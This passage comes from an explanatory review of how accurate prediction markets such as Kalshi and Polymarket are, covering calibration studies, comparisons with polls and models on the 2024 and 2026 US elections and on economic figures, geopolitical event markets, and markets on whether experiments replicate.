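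The timing differs too. Le's slopes for weather markets are between 0.91 and 0.97 from 12 to 48 hours before closing, and the most extreme prices come in the last few hours. Le suggests that traders overreact to weather forecasts. That seems to explain prices the day before better than prices in the final hour, when most of the day's weather has already happened.

### What buyers of cheap contracts lost

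Bürgi and colleagues measured accuracy partly by what traders would have earned. Their data cover 46,282 Kalshi contracts up to April 2025, with prices going back at most ten days before closing. On average, people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit.

The average return per contract was about −20% before fees, even though traders only swap money with each other. Suppose a Yes contract costs 5 cents, its No counterpart costs 95 cents, and the true chance of Yes is 2%. On average, the Yes buyer loses 3 cents, or 60% of her stake, and the No buyer gains 3 cents, or about 3% of his. The two returns average −28%, even though the gain and loss cancel in dollars.

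The average contract bought by a maker lost 10%, compared with 31% after fees for one bought by a taker. Makers who bought at 50 cents or more earned 2.6%.

Bürgi and colleagues compared subjects by fitting a straight line to the gap between outcome and price for each one. The table shows estimates, based on these lines, of what a Yes contract was really worth at two prices.

| Category | Worth of a 10-cent Yes | Worth of a 90-cent Yes |
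|---|---|---|
| Economics | 9.4 cents | 92.1 cents |
| Climate and weather | 9.3 cents | 91.8 cents |
| Financial markets | 8.9 cents | 91.4 cents |
| Cryptocurrency | 8.6 cents | 93.3 cents |
| Politics | 8.3 cents | 90.1 cents |
| Other | 8.1 cents | 92.4 cents |
| Entertainment | 7.4 cents | 89.0 cents |

Prices failed the test of unbiasedness in every category. The favourite–longshot pattern was strongest in cryptocurrency, where 10-cent contracts were worth less than their price and 90-cent contracts were worth more. In politics and entertainment, the pattern was not statistically significant, and the main problem was that Yes contracts were generally overpriced.

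The sample excludes contracts with under $1,000 of trading or a wide final spread, and those in markets open for less than a day. These include many of the contracts whose prices are most doubtful. The results don't cover, for example, a question on vaccine uptake that attracted $300 of trading. The filter also uses information from the end of trading, so someone looking at a quiet contract ten days before it closes can't tell whether it will reach $1,000 and qualify for the sample.

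Above that threshold, the amount of trading mattered little. The bias was largest in the least-traded fifth of the contracts, but it did not shrink steadily as volume rose across the other four-fifths. *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker, 2026) likewise found no systematic tendency for busier markets to be more accurate relative to an outside forecast.

Decker also looked for a causal effect of volume on accuracy. A trader who wins an even bet on one market tends to spend the winnings on other markets she already follows. The extra money from these lucky wins didn't change prices, so it didn't change accuracy either. This result is about the short run, and the prospect of a large market could still encourage people to do better research. But it is a reason to doubt that volume explains most of the differences between subjects.

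### Why two studies of Kalshi disagree about politics

Le finds the strongest lean in politics, while Bürgi and colleagues find no significant lean there. The disagreement is too large to be due to chance. When the price of a political contract rises from 10 to 90 cents, Le's slope of 1.83 implies that the event's probability rises by 96 percentage points. The line fitted by Bürgi and colleagues implies a rise of 82 points, or 85 at the top of its margin of error.

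Weighting probably explains a large part of the difference between Le's results and those of Bürgi and colleagues. Le's main slopes weight each trade by its number of contracts, and the 0.15% of trades above 10,000 contracts account for about 15% of all contracts traded. Bürgi and colleagues give each contract equal weight on each day, however much it trades. When Le counts every trade once, the slope for political markets two days to a week before resolution falls by 0.54, to about 1.29. A 70-cent price then means a chance of 75% instead of 83%, and a rise in price from 10 to 90 cents corresponds to a rise of 89 percentage points in the chance.

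Large trades matter so much because their prices were less accurate. In Kalshi's political markets, the slope was 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract. Polymarket had no reliable difference, and Le doesn't claim to know what caused the one on Kalshi.

The mix of contracts at each horizon also affects the slopes, because most contracts are too short-lived to have a price a month before they close. Le checked this with 2,859 contracts that people traded at every stage, from more than a month before closing to the last day. For the political contracts in this group, the slope was 1.63 beyond a month, then 1.34, 1.24 and finally 1.34 on the last day. Their prices were still too close to 50%, but by much less than in the main table.

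The samples also differ in the prices and dates they cover. Nearly a third of the Yes prices in Bürgi and colleagues' data come from the end of trading, and about two-thirds of all their prices are at most 10 cents or at least 90. Le excludes the most extreme prices and includes the rest of 2025.

Weighting by contracts describes the prices at which most of the money changed hands. Equal weights, which make the political lean look modest, are more useful to someone who picks a question from Kalshi's website and wants to know how far to trust its price.

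### Kalshi's study of itself

In August 2026 Kalshi published its own study of the markets it had settled since 2021. The study found a Brier score of 0.02 just before closing and about 0.09 three months earlier, according to Hoffman (2026) in *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy*. Hoffman describes the data as 2.3 million bets, while Srinivasan (2026), in *Event contract data used as probability gauge, Kalshi study finds*, describes it as 2.24 million resolved markets. Srinivasan's description makes more sense because the exchange has had hundreds of millions of trades.

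Kalshi's researchers used public data, so others can check their calculations. But the company had a strong interest in the result because it was trying to sell its prices to Wall Street at the time. It also chose which measure to advertise.

A score of 0.02 at closing is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because by then one team may be far ahead or the day's temperature already known. If 92 of every 100 contracts were effectively decided and the other 8 were coin flips priced at 50 cents, the score would be 0.02 (8% of 0.25) even if traders had forecast nothing. Le's scores for Kalshi, between 0.119 and 0.185, are much worse, largely because they exclude nearly certain prices and include trades made long before closing.

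The score of 0.09 three months ahead is more interesting, but it is hard to interpret without a baseline. Kalshi has no contracts on a particular day's temperature three months in advance, so the contracts that exist that early are more likely to be on elections, economic figures and championships. Many of those have a long list of unlikely winners. A forecaster who knew nothing about the 30 candidates in the earlier example would have scored 0.032.

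Kalshi also found that its prices were most accurate on elections and economic indicators, and less accurate on sport and on what Donald Trump would say. Hoffman connects this with manipulation, which is easier in the less accurate markets. If the ranking uses raw Brier scores, sport would be near the bottom even without manipulation, because close games are hard to predict.

Scores can differ widely even within one subject. The Laidlaw project's 0.02 for elections comes from 95 events that already had prices five months in advance. Bell's *Live analysis of prediction market accuracy*, which tracks thousands of election contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, gives a combined score of 0.08 the day before the vote. Le's figure for politics is 0.119. All three could be correct, because they are calculated from different prices on different questions.

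### When errors cancel out

The largest comparison covers 1,014,122 forecasts on twelve subjects from Polymarket, Kalshi, the play-money market Manifold and the forecasting site Metaculus. Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues found that events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time. They released the study as a preprint, *The knowability of the future*, before the journal PNAS published it in October 2026.

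Decker was less impressed because a market that gave every team a 50% chance of winning every game would pass the same test. Good calibration across a million questions can also hide errors in particular subjects. *Study from Tel Aviv University*, a Hebrew article by Blizovsky (2026), reports that the study's forecasts were too high on military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low on elections.

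An overall accuracy figure can hide errors in individual subjects. Suppose contracts on wars and elections both cost 30 cents, but the war contracts pay out 20% of the time and the election contracts 40%. An equal mix pays out 30% of the time and looks perfectly calibrated, although every price is 10 points off. Sport and cryptocurrency also make up 63% of the Kalshi questions in Le's data and politics only 3%, so if each question counts equally, even large errors in politics hardly affect the overall result.

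## How markets compare with polls, models and surveys on elections and the economy

Polls, statistical models and professional surveys cover many of the same elections and economic figures as prediction markets, so researchers can check whether market prices add anything to these forecasts. But two studies of the 2024 US election that covered nearly the same weeks reached almost opposite conclusions.

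### Two verdicts on 2024

In *Prediction Markets? The Accuracy and Efficiency of $2.4 Billion*, Clinton and Huang examined more than 2,500 political markets on Polymarket, Kalshi, PredictIt and the Iowa exchange over the last five weeks of the campaign. According to the abstract, as quoted by Good Authority, 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted their outcomes better than chance, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's. Prices for identical contracts also differed between exchanges.

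Crane and Strumpf calculated a Brier score for each forecaster on each day from 7 October to 5 November and averaged the scores. They compared the markets with three models that turn polls into probabilities: FiveThirtyEight's, The Economist's, and Silver Bulletin, which the statistician Nate Silver runs. A dash means there is no score for the full set of races.

| Forecaster | Presidency | Seven battleground states | 19 Senate races |
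|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 |
| Betfair | 0.176 | 0.191 | – |
| British bookmakers | 0.179 | 0.195 | – |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | – | – |
| Silver Bulletin | 0.241 | – | – |
| The Economist | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 |

PredictIt did best and Polymarket did worst in the first study, but in the second study Polymarket did best and PredictIt did worst of the five markets.

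The choice of contracts probably explains much of this. Crane and Strumpf scored contracts on who would win each race, while Clinton and Huang included every political contract they could find, such as whether the Democrat would win by 6% to 7%. Each exchange listed different contracts, so Clinton and Huang's percentages compare the exchanges on different questions. If every favourite were correctly priced at 67%, about 67% of them would win. An exchange that listed mostly contracts on safe states could reach 93% without its prices being any more accurate.

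The measures of accuracy also differ. Under one, a market beats chance if its price is on the right side of 50%. PredictIt's average price for Donald Trump was 53% and Polymarket's was 59.5%, so both count as equally right under that measure. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, were about 0.22 for PredictIt and 0.16 for Polymarket.

In DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, a Kalshi spokesman said the study "completely misunderstands prediction markets". He said the true measure of accuracy is calibration and called Kalshi's almost perfect. The objection is weak because a forecast can be well calibrated and still useless, and because Le found that politics was by far the worst-calibrated of six subjects on Kalshi.

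Clinton replied that the exchanges' inconsistency concerned him more than their accuracy. They priced the same presidential contract differently, and their daily price changes were largely unrelated. In 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets, a price rise one day tended to reverse the next. He concluded that traders were mostly reacting to one another instead of to political news.

Crane and Strumpf found the same price gap, with Polymarket's price for Trump averaging 2.4 points more than Kalshi's, but they count this as close tracking. A trader who bought Yes on Kalshi and No on Polymarket at the average prices would have paid 97.6 cents for a guaranteed dollar. Kalshi's general taker fee would have taken 1.7 cents of the 2.4-cent gain, and Polymarket's international exchange was officially closed to Americans, so a gap of that size could easily last.

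Prices on two exchanges can also be accurate when their daily changes are unrelated. Suppose a candidate's true chance stays at 58% for a month, while the two prices vary independently within a point or two of it. Their daily changes will be unrelated and will tend to reverse, but both prices will stay close to 58%. Clinton and Huang's results are therefore a good reason to ignore a one-day move in a price, but a weaker reason to distrust its general level. On elections that Kalshi and Polymarket both list, Bell reports a correlation of 88.6% between the platforms.

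In *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets*, Aktuğ and Torul (2026) used shorter intervals to estimate how much of the lasting movement in the presidential odds began on each of nine betting platforms. They attributed nearly 85% to Polymarket and Betfair, with Polymarket leading over five minutes and Betfair over an hour. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Polymarket's traders ignored the news, though an exchange can lead the others and still overreact.

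### Thirty scores, one result

Crane and Strumpf's ranking for the presidency depends on a single event. If Kamala Harris had won, Kalshi's score would have been about 0.33 and Polymarket's about 0.35, while the models, which put Trump's chance at 50% to 51%, would have scored roughly 0.25. Scoring the forecasts on 30 days adds little evidence, because all 30 scores depend on the same result.

One close election is weak evidence of whether a market or a model is more accurate. Suppose someone thought Polymarket's 59.5% probability of a Trump victory and a model's 50% were equally likely to be right. Trump's victory was 1.19 times as likely if Polymarket was right (59.5/50), so it should raise her estimate of the chance that Polymarket was right from 50% to 54% (1.19/2.19).

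The study's profit test has the same weakness. A trader who bought one Kalshi contract a day on the presidency, following The Economist's model, would have lost her entire stake, but only because all 30 of her bets would have been on Harris. Followers of the other two models would have lost 92 cents per dollar.

The seven battleground states add little independent evidence, since Trump won them all. The Senate races are a better test because Democrats won some in states that Trump carried, such as Michigan and Wisconsin. In the Senate races, the markets scored 0.090 and FiveThirtyEight scored 0.094, nearly a tie. A trader who followed FiveThirtyEight would have made 5 cents per dollar against Kalshi's prices, and one who followed The Economist would have lost 7 cents. Crane and Strumpf write that Kalshi outperformed leading forecasters "decisively", which fits the presidential scores much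 better than the Senate ones. FiveThirtyEight did better in the House districts, where Kalshi's contracts were new and thinly traded.

One trader may also have affected the ranking of the exchanges. A Frenchman known as Théo held $42 million of bets on a Republican win across four Polymarket accounts, and at one point owned more than 20% of the Yes contracts on Trump. Crane and Strumpf don't estimate how far he moved the price. If he raised it, that improved Polymarket's score because Trump won, but it would have worsened the score if Trump had lost.

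Kalshi supplied the study's trading records and benefits from its conclusions. This matters more for the findings about who traded, which outsiders can't easily check, than for the accuracy scores, which other researchers can recalculate from prices, published forecasts and results.

A third study, Saiegh's *Forecasting the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, found that forecasts of Trump's chances inferred from options on the S&P 500 share index beat both the models and the prediction markets. Saiegh concluded that the models had underestimated Trump's chances and the markets had tended to overestimate them. But nobody knows what Trump's true chance was, and judged by the result alone, the best forecast was whichever gave him the highest probability.

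### The longer record

Comparisons over many elections are more informative. The New York betting markets picked the winner of nearly every presidential election from 1884 to 1940, according to historical research that Crane and Strumpf cite. Joyce Berg, Forrest Nelson and Thomas Rietz compared the Iowa exchange's vote-share prices with 964 polls from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004, and found that the market was closer to the result 74% of the time.

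Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien replied in 2008 that the comparison was unfair, because a poll measures how people would vote today, while a market price forecasts the result on election day. Early poll leads tend to shrink, so they should be discounted before being compared with prices. When Erikson and Wlezien made this adjustment, the adjusted polls beat the Iowa market. They also found that traders expected more change during campaigns than the polls justified. That would leave prices too close to 50%, as Le later found them to be on Kalshi and Polymarket.

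A poll's vote share also differs from a probability of winning. Axios' *New Jersey governor's race* (2025) gives the example of a poll in which 51 voters say they will choose candidate A and 49 say B. If they all vote that way, A's chance of winning is close to 100%, although the poll shows A at 51%.

Converting a poll lead into a chance of winning requires an estimate of how large polling errors usually are. Suppose a candidate leads by 2 points and the errors in the margin follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points. She wins unless the polls overstate her margin by more than 2 points, which gives her a 69% chance. Three months earlier, the standard deviation might be 8 points, and the same lead would give her only a 60% chance. Statistical models make this conversion, so they are a fairer comparison for markets than raw polls are.

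Crane and a co-author tested FiveThirtyEight's model in 2020. A trader who followed its forecasts on PredictIt would have made money only on near-certain contracts, where PredictIt's fees and limits kept prices below $1. In races that were in doubt, the market did better than the model.

In a study that Crane and Strumpf cite, Eric Zitzewitz examined the returns on election bets from 1880 to 2025. He found no sign that bettors had systematically overpaid for left-wing or right-wing candidates. That is good evidence against a lasting political bias, but it doesn't show that the prices were accurate, because errors in different elections could cancel out.

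In the most useful recent comparison, *When Do Prediction Markets Improve Election Forecasts?*, Rossbach (2026) averaged market prices with forecasts from a model that used polls and other political data to predict Senate and governor's races. The table shows how much this lowered the model's Brier score.

| Time before the election | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 28% | 28% |
| 30 days | 5% | 14% |
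| 1 day | The score got worse | Little difference |

The early gains were larger in competitive races and in races with few polls. Rossbach found the same decline over time in a separate set of presidential forecasts.

Averaging can help even if the market is no better than the model. Suppose one forecaster gives the eventual winner a 40% chance and another gives her 60%. Their scores are 0.36 and 0.16, an average of 0.26, while the average forecast of 50% scores 0.25. In general, the gain is the square of half the gap between the two forecasts. If a model and a market both scored 0.15, a 28% improvement would require them to disagree by about 41 points in a typical race. Disagreements that large seem unlikely, so the market prices were probably better than the model three months before the election.

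The dates a study covers also matter. A study of the last five weeks of a campaign covers weeks when Rossbach found the markets' contribution was already shrinking.

### A 95% favourite loses

In August 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket gave Francesca Hong about a 95% chance of winning Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor. David Crowley beat her by less than half a percentage point. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Prediction markets’ reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin* that one of Kalshi's founders pointed out that "5% is not 0%", and that Polymarket deleted a post that had put Hong's chance at 96%.

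The founder was right, but the same defence could be used for any miss. It is more useful to ask how much more likely the miss would be if the prices were inaccurate. Suppose one theory is that candidates priced at 95% win 95% of the time, and another is that they win 80% of the time. Hong's defeat was four times as likely under the second theory, so someone who had thought the first theory ten times as likely as the second should now think it only two and a half times as likely. A loss by a heavy favourite is therefore much stronger evidence about the accuracy of prices than Trump's narrow win in 2024, though not decisive.

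Journalists also notice upsets more than expected results, so a fair test of the markets has to include the favourites who won. If 20 separate races each have a 95% favourite and the prices are right, there is a 64% chance of at least one upset.

Wisconsin was one of several misses that year. Kalshi gave Representative Thomas Massie about a 75% chance in his Kentucky primary in May, and he lost. In June, both exchanges gave Spencer Pratt a similar chance of advancing in the race for mayor of Los Angeles, and he finished third. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal article that adds surprises in Brazil and Serbia. If prices are accurate, one in four 75% favourites should lose, so these cases are weak evidence about the markets' reliability without a count of all the year's elections.

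In Wisconsin, the polls had also predicted an easy win for Hong, and traders seem to have trusted them too much. Assuming polling errors follow a bell curve, a 95% chance of winning requires a polling lead of 1.6 standard deviations. If the standard deviation in a primary is 10 points, that is a 16-point lead.

### The 2026 midterms

The markets correctly predicted that Democrats would win both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, lists the final forecasts, including the one from his own model, FiftyPlusOne.

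| Forecaster | Democrats win the House | Democrats win the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 76% |
| Kalshi | 94% | 75.5% |
| The Economist | 92–93% | About 50% |

The two exchanges were slightly less confident than the best models. The table covers only two results, both favourable to Democrats, so it mostly ranks forecasters by how optimistic they were about Democrats.

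Scores for individual races are mixed. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by people with strong track records, compared its "Superforecasters" with Polymarket on 16 Senate races, using forecasts from the day before the vote. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), published while Alaska was still undecided, gives the Superforecasters 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101 if the Democrat won there, or 0.108 and 0.130 if the Republican did (lower is better).

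Iowa accounts for about two-fifths of the gap in the first pair of scores. The Superforecasters gave the Democrat there a 52% chance, Polymarket's traders gave him 43%, and he won. The Superforecasters were also more confident about the winning Democrats in Ohio and Michigan. The 16 results are not independent, because a national swing links them. Good Judgment was also scoring its own forecasts.

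McClure (2026), in *Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions*, found that Polymarket had a better Brier score than Nate Silver's House model. The result surprised McClure, who warns that it comes from a single election. Two years earlier, Polymarket's House prices had done worse than FiveThirtyEight's model, so a poor record on House races in one year need not last.

The New York Times compared forecasts over the whole campaign. According to the excerpt in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), markets did no better than models for most of the campaign but did better near election day, as polls and forecasts became outdated. In *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (2026), Morris reports that the analysis ranked his model first.

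This is nearly the reverse of Rossbach's result, in which markets helped early and not late. The two analyses measure different things, since prices can improve a model without beating it. Forecasters may also have had fewer fresh polls at the end of the 2026 campaign. Neither pattern looks reliable enough to count on in the next election.

Some other claims about the midterms are hard to interpret. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Polymarket's forecasts were about 98% accurate, according to *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026). Most congressional seats are safe for one party, so predicting a high percentage of winners is not difficult. *Prediction markets vs. polls* (Williams, 2026) reports that markets largely outperformed late polls at picking the winners of several key races, but a handful of prominent races is a poor sample.

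The clearest miss was the South Carolina Senate race, where both exchanges gave the Republican, Darline Graham, a 70% chance on the afternoon of election day. Reuters' *Democrat Andrews’ South Carolina midterm victory defies prediction markets odds* (2026) reports that she lost to Annie Andrews in a state Trump had carried by 18 points. An outcome with a 30% chance is not especially surprising, and the odds had at least implied a far higher chance of an upset than those in Wisconsin.

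Boniello (2026) reports in *Nate Silver Brawls With Kalshi CEO Over Who Deserves Credit* that Kalshi's chief executive promoted his industry's part in forecasting the result, and that Silver publicly disagreed. Credit is difficult to assign because traders can read the polls and models before they trade. In *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?*, Yglesias (2026) wrote in September that prices broadly agreed with the polls and seemed to add little to them. He still found them useful as a check, because traders who suspected that the polls were oversampling Democrats could have bet against the polls.

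### Inflation, unemployment and interest rates

*Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) is the best-known test on economic questions. Anthony Diercks works at the Federal Reserve, and news coverage often calls the paper a Fed study. Axios described it as a credibility win for the industry in *Kalshi prediction market data earns vote of confidence in Fed paper* (2026). But it is a preliminary staff paper, and the Fed's leadership has not endorsed its conclusions.

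The researchers first had to turn Kalshi's contracts into forecasts. The Fed sets its interest rate as a range, and the contracts use the upper end. In July 2025, a contract that the rate would be above 4% after the Fed's December meeting cost 40 cents, and one that it would be above 4.25% cost 22 cents. The 18-cent difference gives an 18% chance that the rate would be above 4% but no higher than 4.25%. Repeating this for every pair of neighbouring contracts gives a probability for each possible rate.

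From these probabilities, the researchers calculated the mean, the median and the mode (the most likely outcome). They compared the inflation and unemployment forecasts with the Bloomberg consensus, which summarises professional forecasts shortly before each release, and the forecasts of Fed decisions with futures on the Fed's interest rate. The table gives the average error in percentage points on the day of the announcement, using data since 2022.

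| Figure | Rival forecast | Kalshi mean | Kalshi median | Kalshi mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Core inflation (without food and energy) | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| Unemployment | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Fed decision | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Kalshi and the professionals were about equally accurate on core inflation and unemployment. On overall inflation, Kalshi's errors were 15% to 22% smaller, which is a useful improvement, but the statistical evidence for it is fairly weak. Diercks and colleagues made 18 such comparisons across the three economic figures, using two measures of error. In three of them, the difference was large enough that luck alone would produce it less than one time in ten, and only one met a stricter one-in-twenty threshold. Luck alone could produce about two results in 18 that meet the one-in-ten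 threshold.

Kalshi also has an advantage in timing. Economists submit their Bloomberg forecasts before the release, while traders can see the consensus and keep changing prices until the last moment. A market that simply copied the consensus would be just as accurate.

Kalshi's own 2025 study found that the exchange's inflation forecasts had 40.1% smaller errors than the consensus between February 2023 and mid-2025, according to Angelo (2026), in *Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions*. The outside researchers found roughly half that advantage on overall inflation and none on core inflation, though the periods and methods may differ.

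For forecasts about 150 days ahead, Kalshi's errors were similar to those in the New York Fed's survey of financial firms. The market may be more useful for showing how expectations change between surveys, because its prices move within minutes, while the New York Fed asks firms about interest rates roughly every six weeks. Before the Fed's July 2025 meeting, Kalshi's probability of a rate cut rose to 25% after remarks by two Fed governors, then fell after a strong jobs report. Kalshi also provides probabilities for a range of unemployment and growth figures, which have no ordinary options market.

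Those probabilities are less reliable at the extremes. Diercks and colleagues tested whether results fell evenly across the predicted distributions, with a tenth of them in the lowest tenth, for example. Low inflation and low unemployment happened somewhat more often than prices implied, and the test gave borderline evidence against the forecasts for both. They suggest that traders may pay extra for protection against bad economic news. They also warn that contracts on extreme outcomes trade so rarely that their prices can be out of date. Kalshi's central forecast for inflation is therefore more trustworthy than its price for inflation above 4%.

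DeFi Rate's *Federal Reserve Study Finds Kalshi Markets Rival Traditional Economic Forecast Tools* contrasts the Federal Reserve study with an analysis from CEPR, a network of economists, that warns of pricing biases. The two are compatible, because Bürgi and colleagues found that economics contracts on Kalshi were biased too, but only slightly.

### The perfect record on the Fed

On the day before each Fed meeting from 2022 to June 2025, Kalshi's median and mode forecasts both matched the eventual decision. Most of those decisions were easy to predict by then, but in September 2024 investors were divided between a quarter-point and a half-point cut. Kalshi's traders thought the larger cut more likely, and the Fed made it. Jared Katz, one of the researchers, told Fortune that much of Kalshi's advantage came from this meeting.

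The Fed normally holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so the record covers about 28 decisions. If Kalshi's traders had thought the smaller cut more likely in September 2024, the mode would have been wrong once, by 0.25 points. Its average error would have been 0.25/28, or about 0.009 points, almost the same as the 0.010 for futures. By the researchers' other measure, which squares the errors and so penalises large ones more, its error would have been about 0.047, more than twice the 0.020 for futures.

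Comparing the mode of Kalshi's forecast (the most likely outcome) with a futures price, which is a kind of mean, also makes futures look worse. Suppose traders put a 90% chance on no change and a 10% chance on a quarter-point cut, and the Fed leaves rates alone. The mode is exactly right, but the mean is off by 0.025 points because it includes the small chance of a cut. Kalshi's own mean had the same average error as futures, and a slightly larger one when the errors were squared.

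A perfect record for the mode also doesn't show whether traders were appropriately confident. They would have had the same record whether they gave the half-point cut a 51% chance or a 99% chance. Brier scores for the full set of probabilities would be a better test, although 28 meetings with one real surprise are still a small sample.

### Why these subjects suit markets

Elections and economic releases are scheduled in advance, so traders can work out how long their money will be tied up. An official count or statistic usually settles the contract. The subjects also attract attention, which brings traders. Volume on one September Fed meeting approached 100 million contracts.

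Traders also have plenty of public information. They can read polls, past results and statistical models before an election, and the Bloomberg consensus before an inflation report. Some figures are partly known before their release. Diercks and colleagues note that much of the PCE index, a second measure of US inflation, can be worked out from consumer price data the government has already published.

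The same advantages make it harder to tell how much traders contribute. Traders can do well by copying a good public forecast, but they may also copy the mistakes in a bad one, as they seem to have done in Wisconsin despite a scheduled vote and an official count.

Market prices helped Rossbach's model most in races with few polls, which is the best evidence that traders do more than copy polls. But even in those races, traders knew the candidates' parties, how the state had voted before and how similar races had turned out over many years.

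## Geopolitics, science and long-range questions

Traders who bet on wars, scientific findings or events years away can rarely consult a poll or wait for a scheduled announcement. Some of these subjects still attract heavy trading. In the week ending 1 March 2026, when the US and Israel attacked Iran, Polymarket users bet $425.4 million on geopolitics, about 18% of all betting on the site, according to Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket Geopolitics Wagers Reach Record as Iran War Escalates* (2026).

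### Monitoring risks without detecting them

Asterisk's essay on useful markets counts 2,821 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket that could help people monitor risks. Typical questions are whether Pakistan will strike India by Friday and whether the US will have at least 10,000 measles cases in 2026. Geopolitics is the largest group. Trading across all 2,821 markets totaled $3.8 billion, an average of about $1.35 million each, but the median was $82,000.

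The author started with about 194,000 markets and removed whole categories that he considered useless, which left 13,500. He then used his own company's software to sort these by how someone might use the answer, and revised the criteria until the results satisfied him. The removed categories included Kalshi's "Climate and Weather", so the count probably misses many markets on storms and heatwaves.

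Most of these markets are short-term. The count includes 199 conflict markets that settle daily or weekly, and only about a quarter of all the markets he considered useful lasted 90 days or more.

He concludes that the markets are useful for monitoring risks but not for detecting them, because a story must already be big before it attracts enough traders. Journalists quote the odds on a widely watched war, but he has not seen a story that began with a market price. In late 2021, a week before the Omicron variant arrived, a Kalshi contract on whether Germany would exceed 35,000 Covid cases cost 3 cents, and it later paid out. The markets have done better on some crises already in the news. In June 2025, prices implied a 58% chance of US strikes on Iran's nuclear programme within the week. Many Middle East experts dismissed the idea, but the strikes took place. These are single cases, and the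 essay gives no accuracy score for risk markets alone.

### The day before a strike

Polymarket has advertised that its prices are 90.4% accurate a month before settlement, meaning that 90.4% of them are on the correct side of 50%. But 74% of its settled Yes-or-No markets ended in No, so someone who always said No would have been right 74% of the time. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) instead measures the share of events that happened for which the price had been at least 50 cents beforehand, which it calls recall.

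The study identified 208 unscheduled events, such as strikes, ceasefires and talks, from 3,686 Polymarket markets on geopolitical conflicts, and dated each by the first web report that met the contract's terms. It compared these with 51 interest-rate decisions by central banks. One day ahead, recall was 56% for the geopolitical events and 100% for the rate decisions. A week ahead, it was 43% and 98%.

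Traders foresaw some kinds of event much better than others, since governments usually announce summits in advance but hide attacks. The median price a day ahead was 97 cents for talks, meetings and calls, 76 cents for sanctions and other diplomatic measures, and 32 cents for military strikes and ceasefires.

Recall can be low even when prices are right. Suppose 100 crises each have a 30% chance of leading to a strike, and every contract costs 30 cents. If 30 strikes happen, recall is zero although every price was right. The 56% therefore measures how much traders could foresee, and a test of calibration would also have to include the events that didn't happen. The Tel Aviv study of a million forecasts included them and found that forecasts on military conflict were too high overall. Fan and colleagues also found false alarms. Of 180 contracts that settled as No because they expired in the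 90 days before an event, 35 had closed at 50 cents or more on at least one day.

The one-day figure also comes from a sample of 193 events with a contract trading at the time, and many of them belong to the same conflicts. The related contracts in the study cover only 45 storylines, such as the confrontation between the US and Iran. The margin of error would be about 7 percentage points either way if the 193 events were independent, and about 14 points if they carried only as much information as 45 independent events.

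### Whether and when

Polymarket often lists the same question with several deadlines. On 21 February 2026, a week before the attack on Iran, it had these prices for a US strike:

| Deadline | Price | Implied chance of a strike since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 20 cents | 20% |
| 31 March | 63 cents | 43% |
| 31 December | 75 cents | 12% |

Together, the prices implied that a strike was likely that year, most probably in March. A reader might have thought it unlikely after seeing only the February contract, or imminent after seeing only the December one. The strike came on 28 February. The contract for that date had fallen to 7 cents the day before.

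Fan and colleagues estimate probabilities for dates between deadlines by assuming that the daily chance of the event stays constant. In this example, the chance of no strike falls from 80% to 37% over the 31 days of March, or by about 2.5% of its value each day. After 14 days it is about 56%, so the implied chance of a strike by 14 March is about 44%.

They used this method to estimate the chance of an event within seven days, on 12,573 occasions. An event followed 3.9% of the time. The estimates had a Brier score of 0.033, while a constant forecast of 3.9% would have scored 0.038. The price of the nearest contract with at least seven days to run would have scored 0.062, worse than both. That contract also pays out if the event happens after the seven days but before its deadline, so its price is too high as an estimate of the seven-day chance.

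Even with the better method, about three in four warnings were wrong when Fan and colleagues set the threshold low enough to catch half of the events. They estimate that only an eighth of the information in prices concerns when an event will happen, and their margin of error includes zero. A few large accounts profited consistently from betting on dates, but tracking their purchases did not improve predictions of events within three days.

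### Betting on whether experiments replicate

Most of the evidence on science comes from markets that researchers set up themselves. In 2012 and 2014, Anna Dreber and colleagues opened markets on 44 psychology findings that other teams were trying to replicate, and published the results in 2015. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined 40 of these findings with those from three later projects.

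Traders were mostly academics. They received tokens, which the organisers converted into money at the end, so nobody had to risk their own cash. The markets stayed open for 10 to 14 days, and traders could buy or sell at any time during that period through an automatic market maker using Hanson's scoring rule. Each trader had already estimated the chances in a survey, so prices can be compared with the same people's estimates.

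A forecast counts as right in the table if it was on the correct side of 50%. The last column shows the best result possible from giving the same answer for every finding. That column and the totals are calculated from the four projects' results.

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Market right | Survey right | One answer for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (Dreber and colleagues) | 40 | 15 | 70% | 58% | 63% |
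| Experimental economics | 18 | 11 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology (Many Labs 2) | 24 | 11 | 75% | 67% | 54% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 13 | 86% | 86% | 62% |
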